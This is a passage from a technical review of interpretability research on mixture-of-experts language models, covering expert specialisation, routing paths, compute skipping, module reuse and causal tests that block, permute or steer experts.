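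Herbst and colleagues offer a second kind of evidence that doesn't depend on labels. They divided the vocabulary into between 10 and 5,000 clusters and measured how far the tokens that each expert promotes differ from the average for its layer. In late layers, the difference was much larger with 5,000 clusters than with 10, which they take as a sign of narrow specialisation. But a finer division tends to increase this measure anyway. If an expert promotes "bee" and the average expert promotes "honey", this counts as a difference only when the two words are in separate clusters. Their random baseline corrects for small samples but not for this effect. Similarly, paths look more specialised than single experts partly because they divide the tokens more finely.

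### Experts as collections of unrelated features

Lasy and colleagues argue that each expert must handle several narrow topics and constructions, because text contains many more of these than a layer has experts. They also argue that the ones an expert handles are unrelated, which they call the Superposed Specialisation Hypothesis. If an expert instead handled related topics, such as anatomy, diseases and surgery, it would be a medical specialist.

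The paper gives two reasons to expect a single expert to handle unrelated topics. Topics that rarely occur together can share an expert without interfering with each other. The load-balancing loss may also contribute, because even when a training batch contains only a few topics, the loss spreads its tokens over all the experts and so splits up each topic. This second reason is weaker for OLMoE, whose batches of 4 million tokens must contain many topics.

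To test the hypothesis, they used sparse autoencoders to break hidden states down into features. For each expert, they selected the 20 features that best indicate when the router picks it. They had a language model describe the features, then sorted all the descriptions into about 50 clusters by meaning. An expert with one coherent field should have all 20 features in one cluster, while 20 features chosen at random would fall into about 16.6 clusters, assuming clusters of equal size. On average, an expert's features fell into 11.3 clusters in layer 20 of gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in layer 15 of OLMoE.

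An expert's features are therefore much closer to a random collection than to a single field, though not completely random. The figure of 16.6 is probably too high, because real clusters differ in size and random features would more often land together in the large ones. Experts may also look more mixed than they are, because Lasy and colleagues assigned each feature to at most one expert. If several experts respond to the same medical features, this rule divides those features among them.

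For example, they describe an expert in layer 12 of gpt-oss-20b as responding to words for bruises and other injuries, technical notation, the last pieces of brand names, and electronic components such as diodes.

Descriptions of this kind predicted routing better than the alternatives, in a test with 15 passages in which the expert was active and 85 in which it was not:

| Method | gpt-oss-20b | OLMoE |
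|---|---|---|
| List of features (Lasy and colleagues) | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| One label from the strongest passages (Herbst and colleagues) | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| List of the expert's 100 most frequent tokens | 0.30 | 0.34 |

The gain over the token list on gpt-oss-20b is about 65%. The abstract for the ICML 2026 conference version of *RouterInterp* gives 77%, but the later text replaces that figure.

A language model did the scoring, and on 150 examples it agreed with human raters 86% of the time, slightly more often than two humans agreed with each other (81%). The scores are moderate. In one version of the method on gpt-oss-20b, precision averaged 0.47, so on average more than half of the passages that matched a description did not use the expert.

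### Why the same labels score 0.8 and 0.3

Herbst and colleagues report scores above 0.8 for most experts, while Lasy and colleagues get an average of 0.31 with the same labelling method on the same model, OLMoE. Much of this gap comes from differences in how the two groups test the labels.

Suppose a label leads the scorer to accept 80% of the passages in which the expert is active and 20% of those in which it is inactive. With ten passages of each kind, the scorer accepts eight correctly and two wrongly, which gives an F1 of 0.80. With 15 active and 85 inactive passages, it accepts 12 correctly and 17 wrongly, and F1 falls to 0.55, although the label is equally good in both tests. A scorer that accepts everything gets 0.67 in the first test and 0.26 in the second.

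The remaining difference probably comes from the choice of passages and the strictness of the scorer. Herbst and colleagues drew their test passages from those with the strongest activity, which the label is meant to describe. Lasy and colleagues drew theirs from all passages with a token that went to the expert, and told the scorer to reject matches that shared only a word or a broad topic. Under these conditions, 19% of the OLMoE labels scored exactly zero because they were too narrow. The two groups also used different language models to write and score the labels.

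So the two results are compatible. An expert can have its strongest effect when closing LaTeX brackets but mostly do other things. A label based on the strongest passages may be useful for finding out what an expert is especially good for, but it is a poor description of when the router uses the expert.

### What "monosemantic by construction" means

*Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* takes the most favourable position on interpreting single experts. Its small language models have 1,024 experts in each of 8 layers. Each expert measures the hidden state along one direction and writes its result along another. The paper calls these experts monosemantic by construction.

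Its own inspection does not support this. The researchers decoded the output direction of each of the 8,192 experts into the ten words it promotes most, then examined the lists. About 15% of the experts were clear specialists, such as one for European capitals and another for "before", "after" and "earlier". About 8% responded to one kind of word and promoted another, 12% collected very common tokens and formatting symbols, and the remaining 65% were moderately polysemantic.

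The construction guarantees one direction per expert, but that direction can respond to several features because a network can represent more features than it has dimensions. The result may still be encouraging, because it is useful to identify even 15% of experts as clear specialists by reading word lists. However, the models have only 76 to 84 million parameters and were trained on Wikipedia articles, and the paper does not claim that the findings apply to large models.

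### How far the positions conflict

The four studies attach meaning to different things:

| Study | Models | Unit | Where its meaning comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues | gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-30B-A3B | Path of top experts | Tokens that take the path |
| Herbst and colleagues | OLMoE, ERNIE-4.5, Qwen3-30B-A3B | Expert | Passages where its output is largest |
| Lasy and colleagues | gpt-oss-20b, OLMoE | Expert | Features that predict its selection |
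| *Geometric Routing* | Small models of its own | Expert with one input and one output direction | Words that its output promotes |

The evidence favours Ye and colleagues and Lasy and colleagues on which tokens an expert receives. Experts in current models receive a mixture, and given how many tokens each one handles, it is hard to see how they could do otherwise. Herbst and colleagues do not really dispute this, since their labels describe an expert's strongest effects.

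Ye and colleagues' conclusion that the path is the natural unit does not follow. Lasy and colleagues suggest that paths might be easier to interpret than single experts, but they also mention another candidate, the set of experts that a token uses within one layer. No one has compared paths with these sets.

*The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* argues that the choice of expert reflects the geometry of the hidden states, which need not match any field or meaning people would recognise. If so, routing follows meaning only at layers where the hidden states do. This applies to paths as much as to experts, because the same linear routers produce both. Even if paths turn out to be monosemantic, the hidden states may be the reason.

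### Comparing paths and experts at equal numbers of categories

A fair test needs one model, one scoring method and equally fine divisions of the tokens. gpt-oss-20b is a good candidate, because both Ye and colleagues and Lasy and colleagues have studied it. It uses four of 32 experts per layer, so a researcher can make finer categories in two ways: by recording more of the top experts at one layer, in order of score, or by recording the top expert at more layers. The numbers of possible categories are nearly the same:

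| Experts recorded | All from one layer | One from each layer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 32 |
| 2 | 992 | 1,024 |
| 3 | 29,760 | 32,768 |
| 4 | 863,040 | 1,048,576 |

The row with two experts is the most practical. Ten million tokens would give each category about 10,000 on average, enough to label and test most categories. Tokens may still be spread unevenly across the categories in the two divisions, so the researcher should compare groups with similar numbers of tokens.

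The labels should come from random tokens in each group rather than the strongest ones, and should have the same maximum length. Testing them on new documents, with the group's tokens as rare as in ordinary text, avoids the inflated scores of a balanced test. Some of the tokens outside the group should be other occurrences of words in it, because otherwise a label that names a single word would score well. Counting the distinct words in each group, as in the cluster comparison, would show which groups bring different words together.

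Two controls would help explain the outcome. One assigns categories by applying a random matrix, instead of each trained router, to the trained model's hidden states. Each matrix has the same shape as the router it replaces, and the model itself still runs with its trained routers. The other control repeats the whole procedure on an untrained model.

If two-layer paths score clearly better than pairs of experts from one layer, then combining routing choices across layers adds something, as Ye and colleagues claim. If the scores are equal, paths look more monosemantic than experts because there are more of them. If random routers score as well as trained ones, the meaning was already in the hidden states, and almost any fine division of them would have revealed it.

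## Reading path length and repeated modules

The counts in the previous sections work best for paths that many tokens share. The number of modules a token used and the number it visited more than once are useful even for a path that occurs only once. The number of modules used varies only in networks that let tokens skip steps. Cowsik and colleagues trained a top-2 vision DNA with a target of skipping 25% of module visits and a top-2 language DNA with a target of 30%.

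### How a DNA learns to skip

To make the routers pick identity modules, which act as skips, Cowsik and colleagues add a bias to these modules' probabilities, but only while the router is selecting modules:

chosen modules = the k modules with the highest ρᵢ + bᵢ

Here ρᵢ is the router's probability for module i, and the bias bᵢ is zero for every ordinary module. The weights in the hidden-state update are still the plain probabilities.

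Suppose a router gives three ordinary modules probabilities of 0.40, 0.30 and 0.20, and an identity module 0.10. With k = 2 and no bias, it picks the first two. A bias of 0.25 raises the identity module's score to 0.35, so the router picks it instead of the second module. The new hidden state is h + 0.40 (M₁(h) − h), since the identity module adds no change.

Gradients do not train the bias. During training, a separate rule compares the number of choices that went to identity modules with a target:

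new b = b + u · sign(target − identity choices)

With 1,000 tokens and k = 2, each step has 2,000 choices, so a 25% target means 500 skips. The identity modules' bias rises by the small amount u if they received 430 of the choices, and falls by u if they received 560.

The paper writes the target as r · k · c̄, where r is the skip ratio and c̄ is the average number of tokens per module. With that definition of c̄, the target is far too low. 2,000 choices spread over 24 modules average 83 per module, so the target would be about 42 skips, or 2% of the choices. The formula gives 25% if c̄ is instead the number of tokens at the step, which is probably the intended meaning.

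The method comes from *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts* (2024), which introduced a bias that affects only the selection of experts, so that load balancing would not interfere with the gradients of the main task. In that version, each expert has its own bias, which rises if the expert received fewer tokens than average and falls if it received more. *Scaling Parameter and Context in Attention* (2026) applies the same version to attention heads.

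Some pressure to skip seems necessary when skipping is one option among many modules. *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (Meituan LongCat Team, 2025) describes a 560-billion-parameter MoE language model with identity experts, and reports that such models tend to underuse these experts without explicit control. But *Adaptive Computation Depth via Learned Token Routing in Transformers* (2026) reports a router that skipped 20% of its operations with no pressure to skip. That router scales each layer's update up or down, so the task loss can train it directly. In a DNA, if both of a token's choices at a step are identity modules, the new hidden state equals the old one whatever the probabilities were, so the router learns nothing from that token at that step.

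The selection rule also affects what a skip means. Suppose each identity module has a probability of 0.01 and a bias of 0.15, for a total of 0.16. A token whose two best modules have probabilities of 0.50 and 0.30 skips neither, while a token whose best two have 0.12 and 0.10 skips both if there are two identity modules. The second token might need little processing, or the router might have no clear preference among the modules, and the skip log looks the same in either case.

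### Compute per token, image and document

Cowsik and colleagues measure a token's compute by counting the ordinary modules along its ribbon and dividing by the number it would have used without skipping:

compute = ordinary modules visited / (k × S)

Here S is the number of routed steps. The vision model has 11 steps and k = 2, so each patch makes 22 visits. If five of those visits are to identity modules, the patch's compute is 17/22, or about 0.77. An image's compute is the average over its patches, and a document's compute is the average over its tokens.

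The bias pushes the overall average towards the target, so an average near 0.75 in the vision model is expected. Only the differences between tokens, images or documents are informative. The measure counts module visits, not arithmetic operations. Attention takes more operations in a module that receives many tokens, so two images with the same score can require different amounts of computation.

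### Busy images and plain ones

Compute per image is roughly Gaussian across the ImageNet validation set. Cowsik and colleagues show four random images each from the top 1%, the middle and the bottom 1%. The high-compute images are full of texture and boundaries, while the low-compute ones are plain and have no clear object. Individual patches with textures and edges also get more compute than flat ones. The paper relates this to Riquelme and colleagues (2021), who found that the patches most important for classification are similar to the high-compute ones.

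We can learn little from the bell shape, because an average over 196 patches tends towards a bell curve anyway, but the width is more useful. If patches were distributed among images at random, the image averages would vary only a fourteenth as much as single patches (√196 = 14). Any larger spread means that whole images differ in how much compute they receive.

Twelve images are a small sample, but the contrast is plausible and easy to test with a standard measure of texture. It is less clear how much of the contrast comes from training. The bias rule needs no gradients, so a researcher could apply it to an untrained DNA until it also skips 25%. If the untrained network also gives textured patches more compute, the pattern is not evidence of a learned strategy.

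In models that process both images and text, the amount of compute a token gets can also depend on the task. *Improving MoE Compute Efficiency by Composing Weight and Data Sparsity* (Kilian, Mkrtchyan and colleagues, 2026) added "null" experts, which do no computation, to such models. Image patches made up 74% of the tokens, but their share of the expert compute fell to 36% in the version that skipped the most computation. The distribution of compute across the same image also changed with the prompt, which a fixed preference for texture could not produce.

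### A sharp peak and a small tail in text

The language DNA spreads its compute much more evenly. Most documents use nearly the same amount, close to the level set by the 30% target, and a few per cent use less. Cowsik and colleagues inspected these few and found HTML code, long lists of web links, parts of bibliographies, and text with many characters from scripts the model had not learned, such as Arabic, Greek and Hebrew.

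They attribute the peak to the diversity and complexity of text, which makes most documents require about the same compute. Averaging may account for some of the sharpness. The model processes up to 1,024 tokens at a time. If single tokens vary equally and independently in both cases, an average over 1,024 tokens varies about 2.3 times less than one over 196 patches.

The paper's conclusion describes the low-compute documents as uninformative or noisy. That fits a list of links, but a Hebrew sentence is as informative as an English one, even if the model can't do much with it. The routers may also give similar probabilities to several modules when the text is unfamiliar, in which case the bias would tip these tokens towards the identity modules. The router probabilities for the low-compute documents would show whether this happens.

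For single tokens, the paper reports that the lowest compute usually goes to particular objects, concepts or symbols that "do not play a crucial role in sequences". This description is hard to check because it gives no rule for deciding which tokens are crucial. The pattern is clearer in LongCat-Flash, where function words, numbers and punctuation consistently get less compute in the first layer. The last layer is less regular, though in a Chinese example the tokens just before punctuation tend to get less. The LongCat team suggest that early layers allocate compute based on the token itself, and later layers based on how hard the next token is to predict.

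### Compute and difficulty

*Understanding Dynamic Compute Allocation in Recurrent Transformers* (Moosa, Lohit and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the amount of compute a model uses reflects a task's difficulty, on tasks whose difficulty could be set. The models apply one block repeatedly and determine for each token when to stop. On arithmetic expressions with 3 to 16 operations, they used more passes for longer expressions, although they were trained without any information about which were harder.

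On school mathematics questions in ordinary language, the relation disappeared. Two versions of the model, one that fixes the number of passes at the start and one that decides after each pass, gave these results:

| Questions | Accuracy, fixed at start | Mean passes | Accuracy, decided step by step | Mean passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 45.7% | 6.06 | 43.7% | 4.11 |
| One extra clause | 24.1% | 6.00 | 23.0% | 4.11 |
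| Two extra clauses | 5.8% | 5.98 | 5.1% | 4.00 |

Accuracy fell by almost 90%, while the number of passes hardly changed. On classic algorithms such as sorting, the models used more passes on larger inputs but still often failed on sizes missing from their training data.

*Post-Trained MoE Can Skip Half Experts via Self-Distillation* (2026) adds experts that do no computation to an already trained model, and finds that the model skips less computation at tokens where it is more uncertain. The amount of computation varies with individual tokens within a response rather than with the difficulty of the task, so overall difficulty may be the wrong thing to look for. Together, these results make it reasonable to treat compute as a sign of how a model processes a token, but not as a measure of how hard the text is.

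### Modules that a token visits twice

The path [3, 1, 3] makes three visits to two different modules, so one visit in three is a repeat. Cowsik and colleagues call this module reuse. It saves parameters but not computation, because the module runs again each time. Nothing in training rewarded reuse, yet it was common:

- 25% in the top-1 vision DNA
- 15% in the top-2 vision DNA
- about 50% in the top-2 language DNA
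- about 23% in the language DNA that learned to skip

The parameter counts suggest even more repetition in the top-1 language DNA. A token in that model uses 406 million parameters if every visit is counted, but 242 million if each module is counted once. Subtracting the embeddings and the two backbone blocks from the smaller figure leaves about nine different modules for 22 routed steps.

Random routing would also produce repeats. If each of 11 steps picks one of 18 modules at random, a token visits an average of 18 × (1 − (17/18)¹¹) ≈ 8.4 different modules, so 24% of its visits are repeats. The top-1 vision DNA's 25% is about what chance would give. For the top-2 language DNA without skipping, which picks two of 72 modules at each of 24 steps, the same calculation gives 26%, about half the reported level.

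The calculation assumes that every step uses all modules evenly, but real routers send more tokens to some modules than to others. Shuffling each step's choices among the tokens, as described earlier for path rankings, would give a better baseline.

### Agreement between two models

Cowsik and colleagues also compared how much the top-1 and top-2 vision DNAs reused modules on each image, and found a good correlation. In both models, reuse was high for complex images without an object to segment. Low-reuse images were harder to describe, but the researchers guess that in these an object fills most of the picture.

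In language, the corresponding comparison showed no correlation, and reuse did not match any notable feature of the text. The paper concludes that reuse in language is most likely random and suggests that discouraging it could improve the models.

Correlating two models' results on the same images is a useful test for any path statistic. Suppose a model's reuse on an image is the sum of a part that depends on the image and an unrelated part specific to that model. If the image accounts for a share v of the variance in both models, the correlation between the models is also v. A correlation of 0.6 would mean 60% of the variation comes from the images. A statistic that reflects only accidents of training would have a correlation near zero.

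The top-1 vision DNA reuses modules about as often as random routing would, but the images with more reuse tend to be the same in another model. The top-2 language DNA reuses modules about twice as often as chance, but which documents get more reuse seems to be specific to the model.

Reuse and compute are numbers, so they can be compared directly across models, but experts have to be matched first. *PRISM* (2026), which trains a vision MoE to combine several existing models (the teachers), matches experts with the Hungarian algorithm. After matching, similar links between teachers and experts reappeared in training runs with different random seeds.

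The language result is weaker than it looks because only one of the two models skips. Within a top-2 model, Cowsik and colleagues found that reuse depends strongly on skipping. They explain that a token that skips less makes more visits and so has more chances to repeat one. Differences in skipping therefore affect reuse in only one of the models, which lowers the correlation between reuse in the two. Documents also vary little in compute, so there may be little pattern to detect. Two models of the same design, trained from different seeds, would be a cleaner comparison. In a figure caption, Cowsik and colleagues interpret the lack of correlation as a sign that skipping decisions are arbitrary, but that doesn't follow when only one model skips.

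The vision models also differ in design and in skipping, so their agreement is more convincing. But as with shared paths, two untrained networks might also agree if reuse depends on something as simple as contrast.

Reuse and skipping were unrelated in the top-2 vision DNA, and Cowsik and colleagues conclude that it uses different criteria for the two. But patches that skip less have more chances to repeat a module, so the simple explanation for language should apply here too. Something must offset this effect, perhaps a wider variety of modules on busy images.

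The paper does not apply the agreement test to compute, the easiest of its statistics to interpret. The analysis includes only one skipping model per domain, so it is unknown whether a second model would also use more compute on the same images or less on the same documents.

### Interpretable allocation and useful allocation

Even a pattern that every model shares could be a poor way to spend computation. The skipping language DNA, as the first section mentioned, did worse than a GPT-2 with 30% fewer layers. Other tests show the same pattern:

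| Model | Loss | Wikitext perplexity | ARC-Easy | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 2.720 | 33.7 | 58.9% | 40.5% |
| GPT-2, 30% shallower | 2.772 | 38.0 | 58.0% | 37.9% |
| Top-2 DNA | 2.674 | 31.5 | 59.2% | 41.8% |
| Top-2 DNA, 30% skip | 2.784 | 52.6 | 52.5% | 35.5% |

Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about each word, and lower is better. ARC-Easy contains science questions, and in HellaSwag the model chooses the most plausible continuation of a text.

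The skipping DNA uses about 314 million parameters per token, close to the shallower GPT-2's 313 million. The paper lists 412 million active parameters for the DNA, but that is what a token would use if it skipped nothing, and tokens skip 30% of visits. The DNA stores 596 million parameters in total, nearly twice as many as the GPT-2.

Skipping raised the DNA's loss by 0.110, while removing layers raised GPT-2's by 0.052. The two DNAs also differ slightly in other ways, such as the number of backbone layers, so skipping may not account for all of the 0.110 increase.

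The gap on Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles, is surprisingly large. The two smaller models differ by only 0.012 in loss per token on web text, but by 0.325 per word on Wikitext, or over 0.2 per token if a word averages one and a half tokens. Perhaps the DNA skips more on text unlike its training data, as it does with HTML. Measuring its compute on Wikitext would test this.

Skipping experts has improved results in other networks. In a smaller experiment for LongCat-Flash, the LongCat team compared a model that always uses eight experts per token with one that selects twelve, some of them identity experts, and uses eight ordinary ones on average. The second had a consistently lower loss for the same average compute. Kilian and colleagues compared a model that always uses four experts with one that makes eight choices, some of them null experts, and uses four ordinary experts on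 average. The second scored higher on reading text in images (87.2 against 85.9) and on counting (71.9 against 69.8). But when three quarters of the choices were null experts, the training loss kept improving while the average benchmark score fell below that of the version without skipping.

The DNA may have done worse because tokens that skip their modules also miss attention. Each module is a whole transformer block, so when a token skips both of its modules, it drops out of attention at that step and no other token can use its information. In both of these MoE designs, a token that skips an expert still takes part in attention. Testing a DNA that has separate attention and MLP modules and lets tokens skip only the MLPs would show how much this matters.

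## Testing whether the path affects the result

A path can be easy to interpret and still have no effect on the output. Suppose a layer has two experts with identical parameters, and the router sends nouns to the first and verbs to the second. A list of each expert's tokens would show a perfect division by part of speech, but swapping the experts would not change the output. Real experts are not exact copies, but routers take as input hidden states that already contain grammar and meaning, so routing would correlate with both even if all the experts computed nearly the same function.

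To test whether a token's path affects the output, researchers have to change the routing and measure the effect. Some train models with different routers, some alter a single expert in a trained model, and a few change the routing at many layers at once. The first two methods may not show whether the full path matters, because a model could need a good router without needing any particular path, or depend on one expert without depending on the sequence that expert belongs to.

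### Training with different routers

Gu and colleagues trained several versions of their smaller model that differ mainly in how the routers work:

| Routers | Perplexity | Average accuracy on eight tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Separate, learned | 12.91 | 47.53% |
| Separate, random and frozen | 16.14 | 45.12% |
| Learned, shared across four layers | 12.29 | 49.62% |
| Learned, one choice reused for eight layers | 13.34 | 47.74% |

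Freezing the routers at random values and training everything else makes perplexity 25% worse, so learned routing contributes. But this result understates how much routing matters, because it measures only the value of training the router's own weights. A frozen router still chooses experts by content, since it sends similar hidden states to the same expert. The layers before it also keep training, so they can learn to produce hidden states that it sends somewhere useful.

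The version with shared routers has the best scores in the table, but Gu and colleagues also removed its load-balancing loss. When both models kept the loss, sharing raised average accuracy by 0.6 points, from 47.53% to 48.14%. When neither had it, sharing raised accuracy by 1.6 points. At 16 billion parameters, again without the loss, sharing raised the average from 48.39% to 50.34%. Sharing routers therefore seems to help, but by less than the table suggests.

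The reason for the benefit is less clear. Gu and colleagues argue that each path gets more training when there are fewer of them. Their informal proof assumes that choices at neighbouring layers are nearly independent, which the 62% agreement in the trained model contradicts. Having fewer paths is also evidently not enough by itself, since reusing one choice for eight layers leaves only 16³ = 4,096 possible top-1 paths but gives worse perplexity than separate routers (last row of the table).

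In *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts*, Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026) go further and argue that the design of the routing hardly affects quality. Their small language models have 1,024 tiny experts per layer. Some versions select a token's experts once per layer, while others select again after each update. Five versions, trained three times each, reached perplexities between 33.93 and 34.72, which were equivalent within a margin of 1 in a formal test. Frozen random routing reached 35.03, and a fixed rule that assigns experts by the token's position reached 36.04.

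One of the paper's baselines limits what we can conclude from this. Each token in these models uses 12 experts, which amount to 12 neurons. A dense network with just 12 neurons per MLP reached 34.49, in the middle of the same range. Choosing among 1,024 experts was therefore hardly better than having no choice, so how the model chooses can't matter much. The result may not apply to large models whose performance depends mostly on their experts. Even in these models, a standard linear router did better, at 32.76, although most of its lead disappeared when Ternovtsii and Bilak gave their own router as many parameters.

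A trained model can depend on the routing it learned even when a different routing design would have trained to equal quality. In the version that chooses three times per layer, forcing the second and third choices to repeat the first raised perplexity by 7.6%, even though the choices already overlapped by 97%.

### Training on a few hundred paths

Gu and colleagues also tested how many paths a model needs. They trained a model with shared routers for 5,000 steps, 1.25% of the full run, and listed its most common paths. They then continued training with only the top 10, 100 or 500 of these allowed:

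| Paths allowed | Average of eight tasks | Average without BoolQ | HellaSwag | LAMBADA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 46.22% | 44.32% | 39.34% | 40.87% |
| 100 | 48.18% | 46.95% | 47.04% | 45.10% |
| 500 | 48.86% | 47.35% | 48.24% | 47.58% |
| No limit | 48.71% | 47.60% | 47.76% | 46.42% |

With 500 paths, the model does about as well as with no limit. The small lead in the second column comes from BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. BoolQ seems to measure little at this scale, since the model with frozen random routers scored higher on it than any other model in the main comparison. The paper reports a standard deviation of about 0.28 points for a similar average, so even the result for 100 paths is not clearly worse. Ten paths are too few, since the model limited to ten is only about two points ahead of the one with frozen random routers on HellaSwag and LAMBADA.

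A choice among 500 paths has an entropy of at most 9 bits, while the unrestricted model with shared routers had a routing entropy of at least 21 bits. If 500 paths are enough, most differences between rare paths probably serve no purpose. This fits the suggestion that many of these differences come from near-ties in the routers.

The strength of this evidence depends on a detail the paper leaves out. Its paths include only one of the four experts used at each layer, and neither the main text nor the appendix explains how the limit applies to the other three. If those three are unrestricted, two tokens on the same path can still go through different experts, with 455 possible sets of three at each layer, and the restriction is much milder than "500 paths" suggests. The unrestricted score of 48.71% also matches none of the paper's main results, so this model must differ from the ones used there.

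The restricted models also had another 395,000 steps to adapt. Their results therefore show that a model can learn to do without rare paths, but not that rare paths have no effect in a model that learned to use them. Testing that would require restricting a finished model without training it further. A second useful control would allow 500 random paths instead of the 500 most common. If those worked equally well, any 500 paths would be enough to train on.

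### Scrambling the experts of a trained model

Permuting experts is a harsher test, because the model gets no chance to adapt. Gu and colleagues took finished models and randomly reassigned the expert numbers at each layer, so the router might still pick number 3 but a different expert would run. With every layer permuted, perplexity worsened by 5,328% in the model with separate routers and by 237% in the one with shared routers. (The paper prints the first figure as "5.328%", but it also calls the shared-router model 22.5 times more robust, and 5,328 / 237 ≈ 22.5.) If the starting values are those in the first table, perplexity rose from about 13 to about 700 with separate routers and from about 12 to about 41 with shared routers.

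The experts in these trained models are clearly not interchangeable, but the damage from permuting them exaggerates how much specialisation contributes to performance. A permuted expert receives hidden states unlike those it trained on, so its output may be harmful rather than just less useful. Frozen random routers raised perplexity by only 25%, because the experts trained with them could learn to process whatever tokens they received.

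More surprisingly, the model with shared routers depends far less than the other on which expert runs, even though its paths are more concentrated and its word groups are reportedly clearer. Gu and colleagues suggest that each of its experts learns a more distributed representation. Alternatively, its experts may do more similar work. In either case, how readable a path is may be a poor guide to how much it affects the result.

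Milder changes to the routing also affect the output. *Expert-Space Exploration in MoE Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds random noise to the routing while keeping the text and weights fixed. As the noise grows, the token that was originally most likely to come next falls further down the ranking. Neither noise nor permutation can show whether a path has the particular effect its label suggests, because both change the routing at random.

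### Changing single experts

If an expert is correctly labelled "words for time", blocking it should make those words less likely. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* tests such predictions in the same small models. Blocking one expert labelled as temporal cut the probability of words for time by 33.7%, and blocking a geographic one cut the probability of place names by 23.2%. Blocking experts for numbers and for connectives such as "moreover" did almost nothing because the router rarely chose them. Pushing the routing towards the temporal expert raised the probability of words for time by a median of 321% over 44 prompts.

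Blocking a random expert changed nothing, but this is a weak control. Most of the 1,024 experts in a layer are inactive for any given token, and blocking an inactive expert can't have an effect. The control should block other experts that were active on the same prompt.

Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*, use that stricter control in much larger models. Their method has four steps:

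1. Give the model a prompt such as "Virginia State Route 33 is located in" and compare its scores for the right answer (Virginia) and a wrong one (Milan).
2. Add noise to the tokens that name the subject, which reduces the right answer's lead.
3. Run the noisy prompt again, but restore the original output of one MoE layer at the last token, and measure how much of the lead returns.
4. Repeat this with the contribution of just one expert.

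In Qwen3-30B-A3B, restoring layer 44 raised the lead by 0.90 on average over 128 prompts. Expert 69 of that layer accounted for 0.46, or 51% of the layer's effect, and restored 0.40 more than other active experts did. Inserting the expert's contribution from a different fact changed the lead by −0.03, so the effect depends on the fact. The effect is still partial, because the right answer never returned to first place.

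In Mixtral, by contrast, the most promising expert restored less than the other active expert in its layer. But the pair the router chose restored 0.30 more than random pairs of experts. The pair therefore seems to be the unit that matters in Mixtral, and a path that lists only the top expert would leave out half of it.

Promoting experts can even improve a model's answers. Bandarkar, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts*, presented at ICLR 2026, looked for experts that were much more active on English mathematics or medicine than on general English text. They then raised these experts' router scores in the middle layers while the model answered questions in other languages:

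| Model | Mathematics, 10 languages | Medicine, 13 languages |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 76.4% → 78.0% | 68.2% → 69.1% |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 57.5% → 58.9% | 57.8% → 58.8% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 68.9% → 71.5% | 63.8% → 64.5% |

The gains are mostly between 1 and 2 points. Promoting experts outside the middle layers, or experts specialised in non-English text, made results worse. English scores on the mathematics test did not improve, as one would expect if the model already used these experts for English mathematics. For mathematics in Qwen3, the intervention promoted only 22 of the model's 6,144 experts.

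Bandarkar and colleagues chose the threshold for selecting experts and the strength of the push separately for each model and task. If they tuned these settings on the test questions, the tuning could account for part of the small gain. The effect went in the same direction across three models and two tasks, so tuning is unlikely to explain all of it. The result supports a causal role for small sets of experts, but they selected each expert individually, so the study does not test paths.

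Changing one expert also changes the path after it, because later routers receive a different hidden state. To measure how much this matters, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients*, replaced an active expert at two or three layers in Qwen3.6 and Gemma 4 and recorded the shift in preference between two answers. They then repeated the replacements while forcing later layers to keep their original experts. The average size of the shift was still 91% of its former value in Qwen3.6 and 93% in Gemma 4. Since most of the effect remained without any later change of experts, experiments on single experts mostly measure the experts themselves and provide little evidence about the path.

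### Replacing the routing at every layer

In *RouteVerify*, Du, Rossi and Hu (2026) changed the routing at all layers to test directly whether information in the routing affects the output. They used 290 pairs of solutions to reasoning problems. In each pair, one solution ends in a correct step and the other in an error, and the model has to judge whether the last step is correct.

In eight of nine MoE models, a simple classifier could tell correct from incorrect steps using only the router scores. Given one step of each, it would rank them correctly 80 to 88% of the time. When Du and colleagues replaced the router scores at every layer with those recorded from the other solution in the pair, the judgement shifted in all nine models, and it shifted more than after a random change of the same size.

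This doesn't show that the models use the routing to judge correctness. Suppose a model's score for "incorrect" is −1 on a correct step and +1 on an error. Any disturbance that makes the model less certain moves both scores towards 0, so each step seems to have taken on part of the model's judgement of the other.

To rule this out, they kept the text fixed and inserted router scores from another problem, once from a correct step and once from an error. If the judgement depends on what the routing encodes about correctness, the scores from the error should make "incorrect" more likely. They replaced the routing at every layer, but this effect was clear in only one of the nine models. Replacing the hidden state instead, at a single layer and only at the last token, had the expected effect in eight.

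The routing therefore contained readable information about correctness and affected the output, but in most models the effect had little to do with that information. Routing might encode correctness in a form specific to each problem, so that scores from another problem would not carry it over, but the hidden states did carry it over. The router reads part of the hidden state, so its scores can reveal correctness even if the model judges correctness directly from the hidden state.

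### Moving a token onto another path

The most direct way to test what a path means is to move a token from one specialised path to another and check whether the output changes as expected from the second path's label. Athmaram and colleagues tried this in Qwen3-30B-A3B. They built a target path from the expert chosen most often at each layer for tokens of one kind. They then raised that expert's router score by a constant large enough to place it among the eight experts that run, without editing the hidden state. For comparison, they did the same with one random expert per layer.

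The clearest case is the colon in a Python type annotation, after which the model normally writes a type such as "int". Athmaram and colleagues pushed this colon and the tokens after it onto the clock-time path at layers 8 to 39. Digits rose from 9% to 79% of the characters in the output, compared with 2% for the random path. The paper describes this as a 44-fold increase, which is relative to the random path. The increase over the unsteered model is about ninefold.

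The prediction was only roughly correct. The steered model wrote strings of digits such as "188108824081", which are not times. Some of the effect came from the text itself, because a digit makes further digits more likely. Steering only the first token raised the share of digits to 21%, and steering the first four raised it to 60%.

Paths for topics had a weaker effect. A path built from Chinese religious words increased the probability of English religious words sevenfold, but only from 0.12% to 0.83%, and the model hardly wrote any more of them. Because the path was built from Chinese words, it can't have raised the English ones simply by repeating the tokens that defined it. Of nine topics, religion and money responded strongly and law weakly. The other six did not respond reliably, so the label on a path did not predict its effect for most topics. The nature path, for example, made words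 about nature less likely and religious words more likely.

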